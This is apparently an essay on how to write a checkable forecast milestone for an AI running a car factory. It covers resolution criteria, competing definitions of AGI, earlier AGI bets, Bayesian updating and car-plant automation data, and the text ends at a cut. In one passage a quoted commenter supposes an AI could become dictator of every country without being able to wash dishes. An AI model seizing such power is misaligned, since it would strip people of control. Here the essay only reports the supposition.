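# How to define an AI milestone that can be forecast: the case of an AI running a car factory from a short prompt

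## What a forecast question needs, and why a car factory is a useful example

To forecast the factory milestone, people estimate how likely it is that an AI system will operate a car factory by a set date, within stated limits on instructions and human help. Milestones like this let people discuss AI progress without first agreeing on what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and forecasters who argue about its date often have different things in mind. A car factory is easier to agree on because people can check whether cars leave the plant and count the people who helped.

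The milestone has five parts. The task is to build a certain number of cars of a certain kind in a plant with fixed boundaries. The human help budget is the maximum amount of each kind of human labour allowed during the test. The instruction limit is the maximum total length of everything people write to tell the AI what to do in this factory. The proof is the evidence an outsider would need to see, such as production records and logs of who did what. The deadline is the date by which all of it must have happened.

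If any one of these is missing, the milestone becomes either trivial or impossible to check. Without a definition of the task, a workshop that assembles one kit car a month would qualify. Without a limit on human help, any existing plant that uses AI for scheduling might qualify. Without a limit on instructions, engineers could write the plant's entire control program by hand and submit it as the prompt. Without a standard of proof, a press release would be enough evidence, and without a deadline, the question could never resolve to "no".

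*The Start Button Problem* (2025) contains a thought experiment about a fully automated car plant that a person starts with one button. In one scenario, the robots find a part missing and, instead of halting, change the car's design to work around it. The thought experiment concerns who is responsible for the result, and it has no date or test attached. But anyone drafting a milestone could start by deciding whether a car with an improvised design counts towards the required output.

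### Criteria, resolver and void rule

A forecast question is a question about the future with a deadline and rules for settling the answer, called resolution criteria. The criteria specify when the answer is yes, when it is no, and when the question is void. The person or panel who applies them is the resolver. Forecasters give probabilities before the resolver rules, and anyone can score them afterward.

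*Question writing and submission guidelines*, published by the online forecasting platform Metaculus, first calls for criteria that leave little room for discretion. Writers should define their terms to the point of pedantry, think through edge cases in advance, and name a fallback in case a data source disappears. The guidelines also include a test credited to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitely whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because someone who could see the whole future would still have to ask what "decline" meant. The guidelines suggest asking narrower questions instead, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050. The factory milestone relates to AGI in roughly the same way that the GDP ranking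 relates to national decline. It is one checkable part of a vague theme, and other parts would be needed to cover the rest.

One loosely defined word can change the answer to a forecast question from yes to no. Suppose a plant makes 200 cars a day with nobody on its production floor. Across the road, thirty people steer the robots remotely whenever one gets stuck, and the car bodies arrive already welded and painted from an ordinary plant with 1,500 workers. Whether an "autonomous factory" built these cars depends on whether the term allows for remote operators and for bodies made elsewhere.

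| | "Factory" means the final assembly building | "Factory" means everything from sheet metal to finished car |
|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous" means no workers on the floor | Yes | No |
| "Autonomous" means no person steers a machine | No | No |

Two forecasters could agree on every fact about this plant and still give the milestone probabilities of 90% and 5% because they interpret its wording differently. Learning more about robots would not resolve their disagreement.

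Real bets have gone wrong this way. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes one that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016, on whether by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. The price and date were clear, but as the deadline approached, it was far from clear what counted as "regularly", "selling" or even a "restaurant". The two sides needed an arbiter, who had to make the terms more precise after the fact. A question about a car factory has more of these ambiguous terms, and people might bet more money on it.

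Metaculus allows only its own staff or an outside authority to resolve questions, and it normally rejects questions that would take staff more than about fifteen minutes to settle. Auditing a car plant takes longer than that, so a factory question needs another body, such as a panel, to inspect the plant and publish a finding that staff can read. Metaculus's checklist for moderators also warns against criteria that depend on somebody saying particular words, since people under pressure choose vague ones. A car company is tempted instead to use strong words early, so forecasters on a question that resolves yes when a manufacturer announces a "fully autonomous" plant would mostly be predicting marketing. The same checklist requires the headline to claim neither more nor less than the criteria, so "Will AI run a car factory?" is too broad for a question about final assembly.

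The void rule covers cases where neither yes nor no would be fair, such as when a fire destroys the records halfway through the audit. Metaculus can resolve its competition questions as "Annulled" or "Ambiguous", and reserves the final decision to itself. Voiding is sometimes unavoidable, but it wastes the forecasts. One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten complained that a favourite question for 2025, about an AI Starbucks order, had been annulled, and took this to show how hard it is to write in all the necessary exceptions.

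The void rule for the factory milestone should probably be narrow. If no carmaker attempts the test, the answer is no, because the event did not happen. Treating that case as void would change the question to what an AI would achieve if somebody tried.

### How far a definition can move a date

The choice of definition matters because rival definitions of AGI imply different arrival dates. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia's version refers to virtually all cognitive tasks. Neither is precise enough to settle whether a particular system qualifies. When the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested that the model Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met OpenAI's definition, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (January 2026) because the model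 could not yet do things like run a vending machine profitably. She added that she would not argue much with anyone who called the term vague, and proposed forecasting something more concrete.

Later in 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra put a rough size on the problem. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, she holds, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median date, meaning the time until the event is as likely as not to have happened. Her own guesses show how. She distinguishes three thresholds for the automation of AI research:

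- "Adequacy" arrives when machines can make at least some progress with no people at all.
- "Parity" arrives when removing the machines would slow the work more than removing the people would.
- "Supremacy" arrives when removing the people would speed the work up.

She expects adequacy within about two years, parity perhaps within four, and supremacy within five, though a newspaper might report all three under the same headline. In a car factory, the equivalent of adequacy could be a plant that makes one car a day with nobody in it, which would count as success if the forecast question didn't specify output.

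*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gap, from a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", meaning that machines can do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so the second should arrive with the first or very soon after.

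Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap, but they list some possible explanations. Before answering the occupation question, respondents considered four particular jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Working through these cases may have made them more cautious. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or thought the occupation question was about adoption, although they were told to think about feasibility.

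That last slip is easy to make. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the occupation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the definition excluded deployment. If professional reviewers can misread the definition, so can survey respondents with many questions to get through.

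The way the question was asked also affected the forecasts, and a well-drafted milestone does not prevent this. Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and half gave the event's probability for given years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's forecast reached 50% probability 17 years ahead and the second group's 34 years ahead, although both groups had the same definition.

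The survey's dates are now outdated. The same researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics. The gap between the two definitions is still useful, since it also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

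A resolver also could not apply either definition, because "feasible" refers to what machines could do if somebody chose to build them, and Tetlock's clairvoyant sees only what people actually build. The factory milestone avoids this problem by requiring a run in a real plant, and it includes physical work from the start. But the answer then depends partly on whether anyone with a car plant wants to try.

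Narrowing the target has another drawback. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the need for checkable criteria generally makes forecast dates earlier, because a narrower target is easier to hit. They report that the median AGI date on Metaculus fell from about 2070, as forecast in 2020, to about 2033 in early 2026, but point out that the platform's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI do. A car factory could well be an exception, because so much of the work is physical.

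When people share a definition, their remaining disagreement is about the world. Cotra and Lee share a fairly concrete one in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), where they debate when AI systems, with their factories, mines and robots, will be able to keep growing their own population without any human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Lee doubts that robot hands, repair costs and AI's grasp of factory workers' unwritten knowledge will improve fast enough, while Cotra thinks that robots mainly lack intelligence and that they will get it. Both can name observations from the next few years that would change their minds. Their argument is far more useful than one about whether Claude Opus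 4.5 was AGI, and much of it concerns things found in a car plant.

### What makes a milestone worth forecasting

A forecast question should be worth asking as well as clear. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (Second Thoughts, 2023), the software engineer Steve Newman describes what makes a good milestone. It should be clearly defined, straightforward to evaluate, and indicative of real impact on the economy and society. It should also bear directly on the question of interest instead of on an easier stand-in, and it should not allow degenerate solutions, which are results that meet the letter of a milestone but not its purpose.

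Newman calls these stand-ins proxy tests. Chess served as a proxy for reasoning until programs came to play it very well by searching through possible moves and judging positions with rules of thumb, a method that can't be used to reason about anything else. In 2023 GPT-4 could pass the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliability that legal practice requires. Proxy tests are attractive because they are closed, meaning that everything the candidate needs is on the board or in the exam booklet, but this also allows solutions that don't work outside the test. Newman notes that AI had tended to beat expectations on artificial problems and fall short of them on self-driving cars, and he concludes that milestones should be real tasks with money at stake. By this reasoning, a simulated car factory would be convenient but a poor substitute for a real one, because it would contain only the breakdowns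 its programmers had thought of.

Real tasks can have degenerate solutions too. A question about when a computer would first write a published book could have resolved in 1984, when *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* appeared, with 120 pages of stories, aphorisms and poetry by a program called Racter. Newman doubts that anyone would have published the book if a person had written it, and the program had none of the abilities that authorship normally requires. He thinks any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time" can be met by a stunt like this. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions" among the ways a forecasting question fails.

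The first car factory run by an AI would be at least as good a publicity stunt as Racter's book. A company could have a language model press the start button in a plant that conventional robots already ran almost alone, move its workers from the floor to a remote control room, or build a few dozen cars at a huge loss and recover the money through publicity. On Newman's list, the factory does well on economic impact and directness. It does badly on degenerate solutions, at least in its one-sentence form, so most of the drafting effort has to go into ruling them out.

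Newman acknowledges that most of his own proposals have flaws. The most common is that progress changes the task. If the measure is the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI can handle, each improvement in AI clears away the easy requests, so the score never rises far above zero. A fixed limit on human labour in a car plant would probably have the opposite problem. It would get easier to meet without any advance in AI, because ordinary automation keeps removing human jobs before any test begins. A limit set relative to the typical plant at the time would adjust for this, but forecasters would then have to predict how the industry changes as well.

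Newman thought only two of his milestones met every criterion. One was acing the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, though he is wary of exams. The other was for a robot to do the laundry in a stranger's house, consistently and in several houses. Each house must be new to both the robot and its developers, and the robot gets about as much help as a house-sitter would, which is a short talk with the owner about where things are and which machines have quirks. This is a small version of the factory milestone, with a real site and limits on both instructions and help.

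## What meeting the milestone would say about general AI

Anyone drafting a factory milestone should first decide what it is meant to show, because the rules depend on that. Suppose an AI runs a plant through a few hundred people who wear cameras and earpieces, and tells each of them which part to pick up and where to put it. This should probably count if the milestone is meant to show that AI can do the thinking in a complicated business, but clearly not if it is meant to show that AI could keep industry going without people. Cotra and Lee discuss this arrangement for a whole society, and Lee thinks it could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a sensible cost. So two readings of "an AI runs a car factory" could easily be met ten years apart.

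Many people will want the milestone to tell them something about AGI, and what it can tell them depends on which definition they use.

### Rival definitions and how to score them

OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine definitions of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) see two strengths in this definition. It depends on results, not on a system's inner workings, and economic value is at least a possible way to measure those results. But they object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They add that laws or customs could keep a capable system from qualifying, because a system creates economic value only when somebody uses it. They also find it unclear whether physical work counts, though they guess that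 OpenAI didn't mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

The definition has no list of jobs and no pass mark, which became awkward when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company thinks the model likely marks the onset of AGI. A reporter asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

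Outside researchers didn't settle the matter either. Two weeks later, Musser interviewed several of them for the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they were general even when they weren't very good. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before it was popular, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. They seem to disagree much more about what "AGI" means than about what Astra can do.

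*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI by mental abilities, as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of human ability tests, into ten areas such as reasoning, working memory and vision. Each area counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from recent experience. An AI running a factory would need that ability, or very good records, to remember weeks later that one of the welding robots drifts when the building is cold.

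Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and specialised economic know-how, and they don't offer the score as a direct predictor of automation. An AI could score 100% without knowing how to run a paint shop. The total can also hide a gap, because an AI with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth still scores 90%. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten scores in a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. The ten include autonomy and physical embodiment, which brings this scale closer to factory work.

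Morris and colleagues define levels of AGI by how well a system performs compared with skilled adults and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A "Competent AGI" would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" would reach the 90th percentile. They place OpenAI's definition higher still. A system can qualify through a demonstration, without being deployed. Physical skills make a system more general but are not required. Nobody can yet apply the levels strictly, because there is no standard set of tasks. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* uses a different scale, based on how long a task takes people. A "1-minute AGI" beats people at tasks such as answering questions about a short text, and a "1-month AGI" beats them at work that takes a month. Running a plant for weeks would be near the top of that scale.

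The oldest definition of artificial general intelligence fits a factory best. Morris and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, whose definition required AI to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed.

Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI. She prefers to talk about the self-sufficient AI population that she and Lee debate, which could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, the AIs would have to maintain power stations and data centers. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power sources. She considers this more concrete than AGI because people lose interest when they hear phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all", and they interpret them in very different ways.

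Unlike Morris and colleagues, Cotra wants deployment to count. An AI that could run a power station doesn't help the AI population survive if people still run the station and there are no robots to replace them. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about what will happen.

Nobody can run the test for her milestone in practice. She also expects a period when a few people still do scattered jobs and it isn't clear how replaceable they are. That is one reason to forecast weaker versions, such as how many people a given population of AIs needs. She guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people. The factory milestone applies the same count to a single plant.

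| Definition | Does physical work count? | Does the AI have to be in use? | What a factory pass would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Unclear | Apparently | One line of work among many |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | No | Indirect evidence about memory, planning and reasoning |
| Morris and colleagues | It helps, but isn't required | No | One hard task, partly physical |
| Cotra | Yes | Yes | One link in a long industrial chain |

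### What became of earlier task lists

Several people have tried to pin AGI down with a list of tasks and then bet on it. In 2022 Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, and the scientist Gary Marcus responded with a $100,000 bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, explain that other supporters soon raised the pool to $500,000. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these five things:

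- watch a film and explain what is going on, including the characters' motives
- read novels and reliably answer the same sort of questions
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk had not replied when the article appeared. It is hard to say how many of the tasks AI has met since, because the published list has no pass marks. AI has probably met the proof task, since AI systems now write computer-checkable proofs of major new theorems. Current models can discuss films and novels well, but nobody specified how many mistakes "reliably" allows. The cooking task looks furthest from being met. Marcus later agreed a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and they had to soften and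 clarify its mathematics task after Daniel Litt, a mathematician, raised concerns.

Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, were much more careful about criteria. In April 2022 they offered to bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three to one in their favour. Four of the events were results on tests:

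- over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam
- over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- over 80% on the hardest programming problems in a collection called APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The fifth was a training run of enormous size or cost. The sixth was a robot that could wash dishes and put them away without pre-programmed movements, taking at most 120% of the time a person takes and making errors in fewer than 1% of trials. The last was a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

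Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, years before either deadline. They were right to concede, because two of the bet's events were enough to lose it, and two have since happened. Models passed 90% on a sample of MATH in 2024, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 olympiad. In July 2026 AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had achieved perfect olympiad scores.

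Anyone drafting a milestone can learn from Barnett's account of what went wrong. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he finally downloaded it, he estimated that about 80% of the problems were simple plug-and-chug exercises. Programs could pass the APPS checks without being correct. Most drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so the Tesla condition was weaker than the human-level driving he had in mind. The dishwashing robot was the only item he still thought he and Besiroglu were fundamentally right about. It is unclear whether any robot has met their standard since.

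Barnett had earlier written a question for Metaculus that puts several tests together. For Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to catch it out
- assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from ordinary instructions
- score at least 75% on every MMLU subject and 90% on average
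- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS

The system must also be able to, for example, explain its answers or report on its progress with the car, which rules out a bundle of four separate programs. Language models have reached the 90% average on MMLU, but this doesn't show that the other conditions have been met. Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open in December 2026, three months after OpenAI's announcement. The estimate was then April 2030, compared with October 2033 a little over a year earlier.

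The model car task is the most similar to the factory milestone, but it involves one small car instead of thousands of large ones. Even so, some forecasters think the whole question is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid system that can't develop new skills could pass all of it. The market put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, though it had only seven traders.

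AI seems to have mastered the mathematics on these lists before the physical tasks, which involve a kitchen, dishes and a model car. A factory milestone would therefore test physical skill, which exam scores mostly don't measure, but the doubt about whether physical skill has much to do with general intelligence would apply to it too.

### Why the inference can fail in both directions

Morris and colleagues argue that failing some of Marcus's five tasks may show that a system isn't an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them all would show that it is. The same applies to most such lists. With a car factory, neither failing nor passing would reliably show whether a system is an AGI.

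A plant could pass the test without general AI. Lee expects specialised robots to take over 95% to 99% of a job while a person does the rest. A company that spent years designing one plant around one simple car could perhaps eliminate the person's share too, by redesigning the car so that nobody has to reach behind the dashboard. The plant would then rely on the general intelligence its engineers applied before the test began. A pass is better evidence of general ability when the AI has to handle events the engineers didn't plan for, such as a broken machine or a supplier's late change to a part.

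General AI could also exist for years while the milestone went unmet. One reason might be a lack of suitable robots. Lee points out that a robot is of little use to a business if it goes back to its maker every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Another reason might be money. Lee visited Starship, which makes small delivery robots for pavements, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but the robots still weren't everywhere, although they had needed no major breakthrough in hardware. Regulators or unions could also object to an empty plant.

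Commenters on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer debated whether AGI could arrive before robots can do household chores. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes, since AGI would then be arriving "pretty much out of nowhere". One commenter replied that an AGI might become dictator of every country on earth without being able to wash a dish. Another said this could happen if an AI were extraordinarily good at writing software, including its own, but not much better than today's systems at modelling the physical world. For anyone who finds that plausible, an AI's failure to meet the factory milestone would offer little reassurance.

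Cotra's case for including deployment is weaker for cars than for AI itself. She expects adoption within the AI industry to lag behind capability by at most a couple of years, partly because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. Carmakers sell a heavily regulated consumer product and may gain little from removing the last few workers. Lee raises the same doubt about chip plants, where replacing people would save little beyond their wages if they aren't what limits output.

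### How far a pass or a fail should move a belief

Bayes' rule turns these doubts into numbers. Let G mean that general AI exists at the deadline, under whichever definition the forecaster prefers. The forecaster needs the probability of G before seeing the result, the chance of a pass if G is true, and the chance of a pass if G is false. Then:

P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) × P(G) ÷ [P(pass | G) × P(G) + P(pass | not G) × P(not G)]

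Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that general AI exists. If it does exist, they give a plant only a 30% chance of passing, because robots, money or permission may be missing. If it doesn't, they give a plant a 5% chance of passing through narrow automation. A pass then raises their belief that general AI exists to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.025), or about 86%. A fail lowers it to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.475), or about 42%.

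The numbers are invented, but the lopsided result doesn't depend much on them. A pass moves the belief a long way because it would be surprising without general AI. A fail moves it only a little, since a fail was likely in either case. Changing how strict the milestone is changes both effects:

| Version of the milestone | Chance of a pass with general AI | Chance of a pass without it | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
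|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Fairly strict | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| Extremely strict | 3% | 0.1% | 97% | 49% |

The forecaster would learn little about general AI from the loose version, whether or not a plant passed. A pass under the extremely strict version would be almost conclusive evidence of general AI, but the forecaster gives that less than a 2% chance and would learn almost nothing if no plant passed. A drafter interested in general AI should look for rules that general AI would satisfy fairly often but narrow automation rarely would.

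How much a pass should change someone's mind also depends on how likely they thought general AI was beforehand. In the fairly strict version, a pass is six times as likely with general AI as without it, so it multiplies the odds of general AI by six. A sceptic who started at 10% should move to 40%, which still leaves general AI less likely than not. A pass would not change the view of someone who already agrees with Agüera y Arcas that AGI arrived years ago.

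If the question resolves "no", the resolver should also publish the reason, because a failed attempt can be stronger evidence against general AI than no attempt. Suppose that with general AI, a carmaker attempts the test 40% of the time and succeeds in three attempts out of four. Without it, a carmaker tries 25% of the time and succeeds in one attempt out of five. These figures give the same 30% and 5% chances of success as before. If a carmaker tries and fails, the belief that general AI exists drops from 50% to 33%, but if nobody tries, it drops only to 44%.

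### Whether a bad definition is worse than a vague one

Some people would object to using such a milestone at all. They argue that intelligence is hard to measure, and that a poor measure leaves people worse off than admitting the concept is vague. A hospital that judged its care by how quickly patients went home would have a precise number but a worse idea of its care than before. Similarly, a forecaster who watches a car factory to learn about AGI may learn a lot about car manufacturing but little about AGI.

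Barnett's experience gives this some support. When an AI did unexpectedly well on MATH, he lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%, but moved his median date for AGI by only a few years, because he had mainly learned that the test was easy. His dates also depended heavily on how AGI was defined. In 2023 he gave a median of 2025 if it meant very high scores on college exams and 2047 if it meant radically transforming the human condition.

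But vague concepts also have drawbacks, and Cotra gives an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. At a conference in New York, a moderator asked her panel whether AGI, defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. About seven of the ten panellists said yes. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked some of them about this, they switched to a much weaker definition and suggested that AGI more or less existed already. The panel had appeared to agree with people who expect AI to transform the world, but it expected something closer to business as usual. A question about how many workers a car plant will need in 2035 would have been harder to reinterpret.

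The objection is strongest against a question that has "general AI" in its headline but is resolved by four particular tests. Someone asking about a car factory can claim less. Cotra thinks it is good that many people who believe AGI is already here would find her self-sufficiency forecast absurd, because this exposes a disagreement that the word "AGI" was hiding. A car factory milestone could expose disagreement in the same way on a smaller scale, even if people never agree on what meeting it proves about intelligence.

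For the car factory, a sensible claim is that AI can run a complicated physical business, and cope with its surprises, with very little human labour of any kind. This excludes a plant full of people taking instructions through earpieces. Readers who care mainly about AGI can use Bayes' rule with their own probabilities to estimate what meeting the milestone would imply about it.

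## Choosing the plant, the product and the required output

To define the task, a drafter has to decide which plant the AI runs, what it builds there and how much. Those decisions depend on how a car plant works today. Presses stamp sheet metal into panels, robots weld the panels into a body, the paint shop coats it, and workers on the assembly line add almost everything else, from the motor to the seats. Other people inspect the cars, bring parts to the line, repair machines and plan what to build next.

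### What machines do and what people still do

Decades ago, machines took over most of the work that comes before final assembly. Jürgens traces this through the history of Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen in *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, using the "degree of automation", the share of production steps that machines carry out. The table compares his figures from around 1990 with those for BMW's new plant in Debrecen, Hungary, which come from Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *BMW’s Debrecen plant showcases iFactory concept in action*.

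| | Press shop | Body shop | Paint shop | Final assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese carmakers' most automated lines, 1993 | 94% | 91% | 51% | 10% |
| Volkswagen, Wolfsburg, 1991 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Average US plant, 1989 | No figure | 94% | 59% | 1.5% |
| BMW, Debrecen, 2025 | No figure | 100% | 100% | About 20% |

In the press shop, people mainly watch and maintain the machines. One 80-metre Volkswagen press from 2010 makes roofs, side panels and other parts in a single day. Changing its tools takes minutes and needs little human help.

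Body shops still need workers, although welding looks equally automated and BMWBlog counts nearly 1,000 robots in Debrecen's body shop. BMW board member Milan Nedeljković said that even fully automated areas need hundreds of skilled people for maintenance, programming and optimisation. At Wolfsburg in 2015, two-thirds of body shop jobs involved working with machines, and about a third of those were simple jobs such as loading parts. The table can still show 100% because the degree of automation usually covers only the steps that make the car, and leaves out repairs, inspection and the supply of parts. A building with hundreds of workers could therefore meet a milestone that required "100% automation".

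The paint shop is similar. Harbour, Schmidt and Berking (2018) estimate that it is more than 90% automated in most mature markets. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a car spent 12 hours in the paint shop and travelled four miles past more than 100 robots. People mostly prepare surfaces, check quality and handle special cases.

Final assembly employs about two-thirds of the workers, according to Harbour and colleagues. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?*, a consultant estimates that final assembly in Western Europe is only 20% to 35% automated. Robots do heavy or highly standardised jobs, such as fitting windows, running tests and joining the body to the powertrain. People do most of the rest, partly because one line often builds several models with different options.

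The wiring harness, the branching bundle of cables that connects a car's electrical parts, is especially hard for robots to handle. A robot can weld a steel panel by repeating the same movements because the panel keeps its shape, but a harness bends and its branches pull on one another. *A Systematic Literature Review of Computer Vision Applications* (2023) explains that a robot has to recognise a long, uneven shape, work out how it is lying, apply the right force and avoid tying knots that could block the work or break the harness. Pedro Pacheco, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says harness work and cabin assembly are jobs that mostly only people can do, even in the most advanced factories.

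Carmakers have tried to automate assembly before. In the 1980s Volkswagen built Hall 54 at Wolfsburg, where most cars passed through long rows of automatic machines. The machines often broke down and couldn't handle the number of models and options, which grew faster than the planners had expected. Volkswagen gave up the concept in 1997. Toyota tried comprehensive automation at its Tahara plant, judged it a failure and dismantled it. In 2018 Toyota presented an assembly hall with a single robot as a model for the future. It builds several models on one line there, so a company with few robots may have chosen not to automate more, rather than being unable to.

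Cameras and AI now do part of the inspection. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Humanising Automation* lists systems that look for cracks in pressed parts at Audi's Ingolstadt plant, weld spatter at Neckarsulm and assembly defects at BMW's Regensburg plant. These systems mostly help inspectors find and rank problems faster.

BMW Group says the layout of its Debrecen plant allows up to 80% of parts to go straight to the assembly line. Driverless vehicles carry parts in some plants, but people supervise the fleets and still do much of the routine handling.

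More automation makes maintenance more important, because a failure at one automatic station can stop a large part of the line. Repairs may be nearly as hard for robots as wiring harnesses are, since a technician often has to reach into a cramped machine to fix something that hasn't broken in that way before.

Planning involves almost no physical work. Debrecen's customers can change their cars' specifications up to six days before production, so the plant reschedules every week, and AI helps to find workable plans. A language model could probably take over much of this planning long before robots can fit a harness. The milestone therefore has to require both planning and physical work if it is meant to test both.

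### How many hours a car takes

Hours per vehicle, the human labour hours spent in the plant for each completed car, are a better measure of how much work is left than automation shares. In 1914 Ford needed 73 hours per car for body and assembly work. By 1926 it needed 33, but in 1974 it still needed 29, and an industry benchmark for 2008 was 24.3. Jürgens attributes the slow progress since the 1970s largely to the growing number of models and options. Engine work, where machines do more, fell from 23.1 hours in 1914 to 4.3 in 2008.

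Current figures are harder to find because carmakers usually keep them secret, but we can make rough estimates from public numbers. Debrecen has more than 2,000 direct jobs, and Daily News Hungary reports that it ran two shifts and built 30 cars an hour. If half of 2,000 people work each shift, they put in 1,000 labour hours for every 30 cars, or about 33 hours per car. Volkswagen (2026) reports that its electric car plant in Emden, Germany, employs around 7,700 people and built about 147,000 cars in 2025. If each person works 1,500 hours a year, that is about 79 hours per car.

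| Plant or benchmark | Hours per car | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, North America, 1974 | 29 | Body and assembly, including support staff |
| Industry benchmark, 2008 | 24.3 | Body and assembly |
| BMW, Debrecen | About 33 | Rough estimate from direct jobs |
| Volkswagen, Emden, 2025 | About 79 | Rough estimate from everyone employed at the site |
| Renault 5, 2025 | 10 | Unclear |

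The Emden estimate includes everyone at the site, whatever their job, and the two plants may buy different amounts of finished work from suppliers, so these figures don't show that Emden is less than half as efficient as Debrecen.

The Renault figure is a good example of a number to keep out of resolution criteria. Renault Group (2023) set a target of nine hours' "production time" for the Renault 5, and Autozine (2025) reported after visiting the factory that building one took ten hours. Neither source specifies whether these are hours of labour or elapsed hours. Five people working on a car for two hours do ten hours of labour, but a car that spends ten hours in the plant could take far more or far less labour than that.

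Tesla is another uncertain case. Jürgens cites a report that casting large parts of the underbody in one piece cuts production to about 10 labour hours per car, and a projection that this could fall to one hour. He doubts that castings save much labour by themselves, because they replace welding that robots already did.

A drafter who wants a published standard could start from the Harbour Report, an annual productivity study. Assembly Magazine describes it as covering assembly, stamping and powertrain work, plant by plant. For the running example, suppose a comparable staffed plant needs 30 hours of labour per vehicle from sheet metal to finished car. Building 30,000 cars would then take 900,000 hours.

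### Which plant and which work

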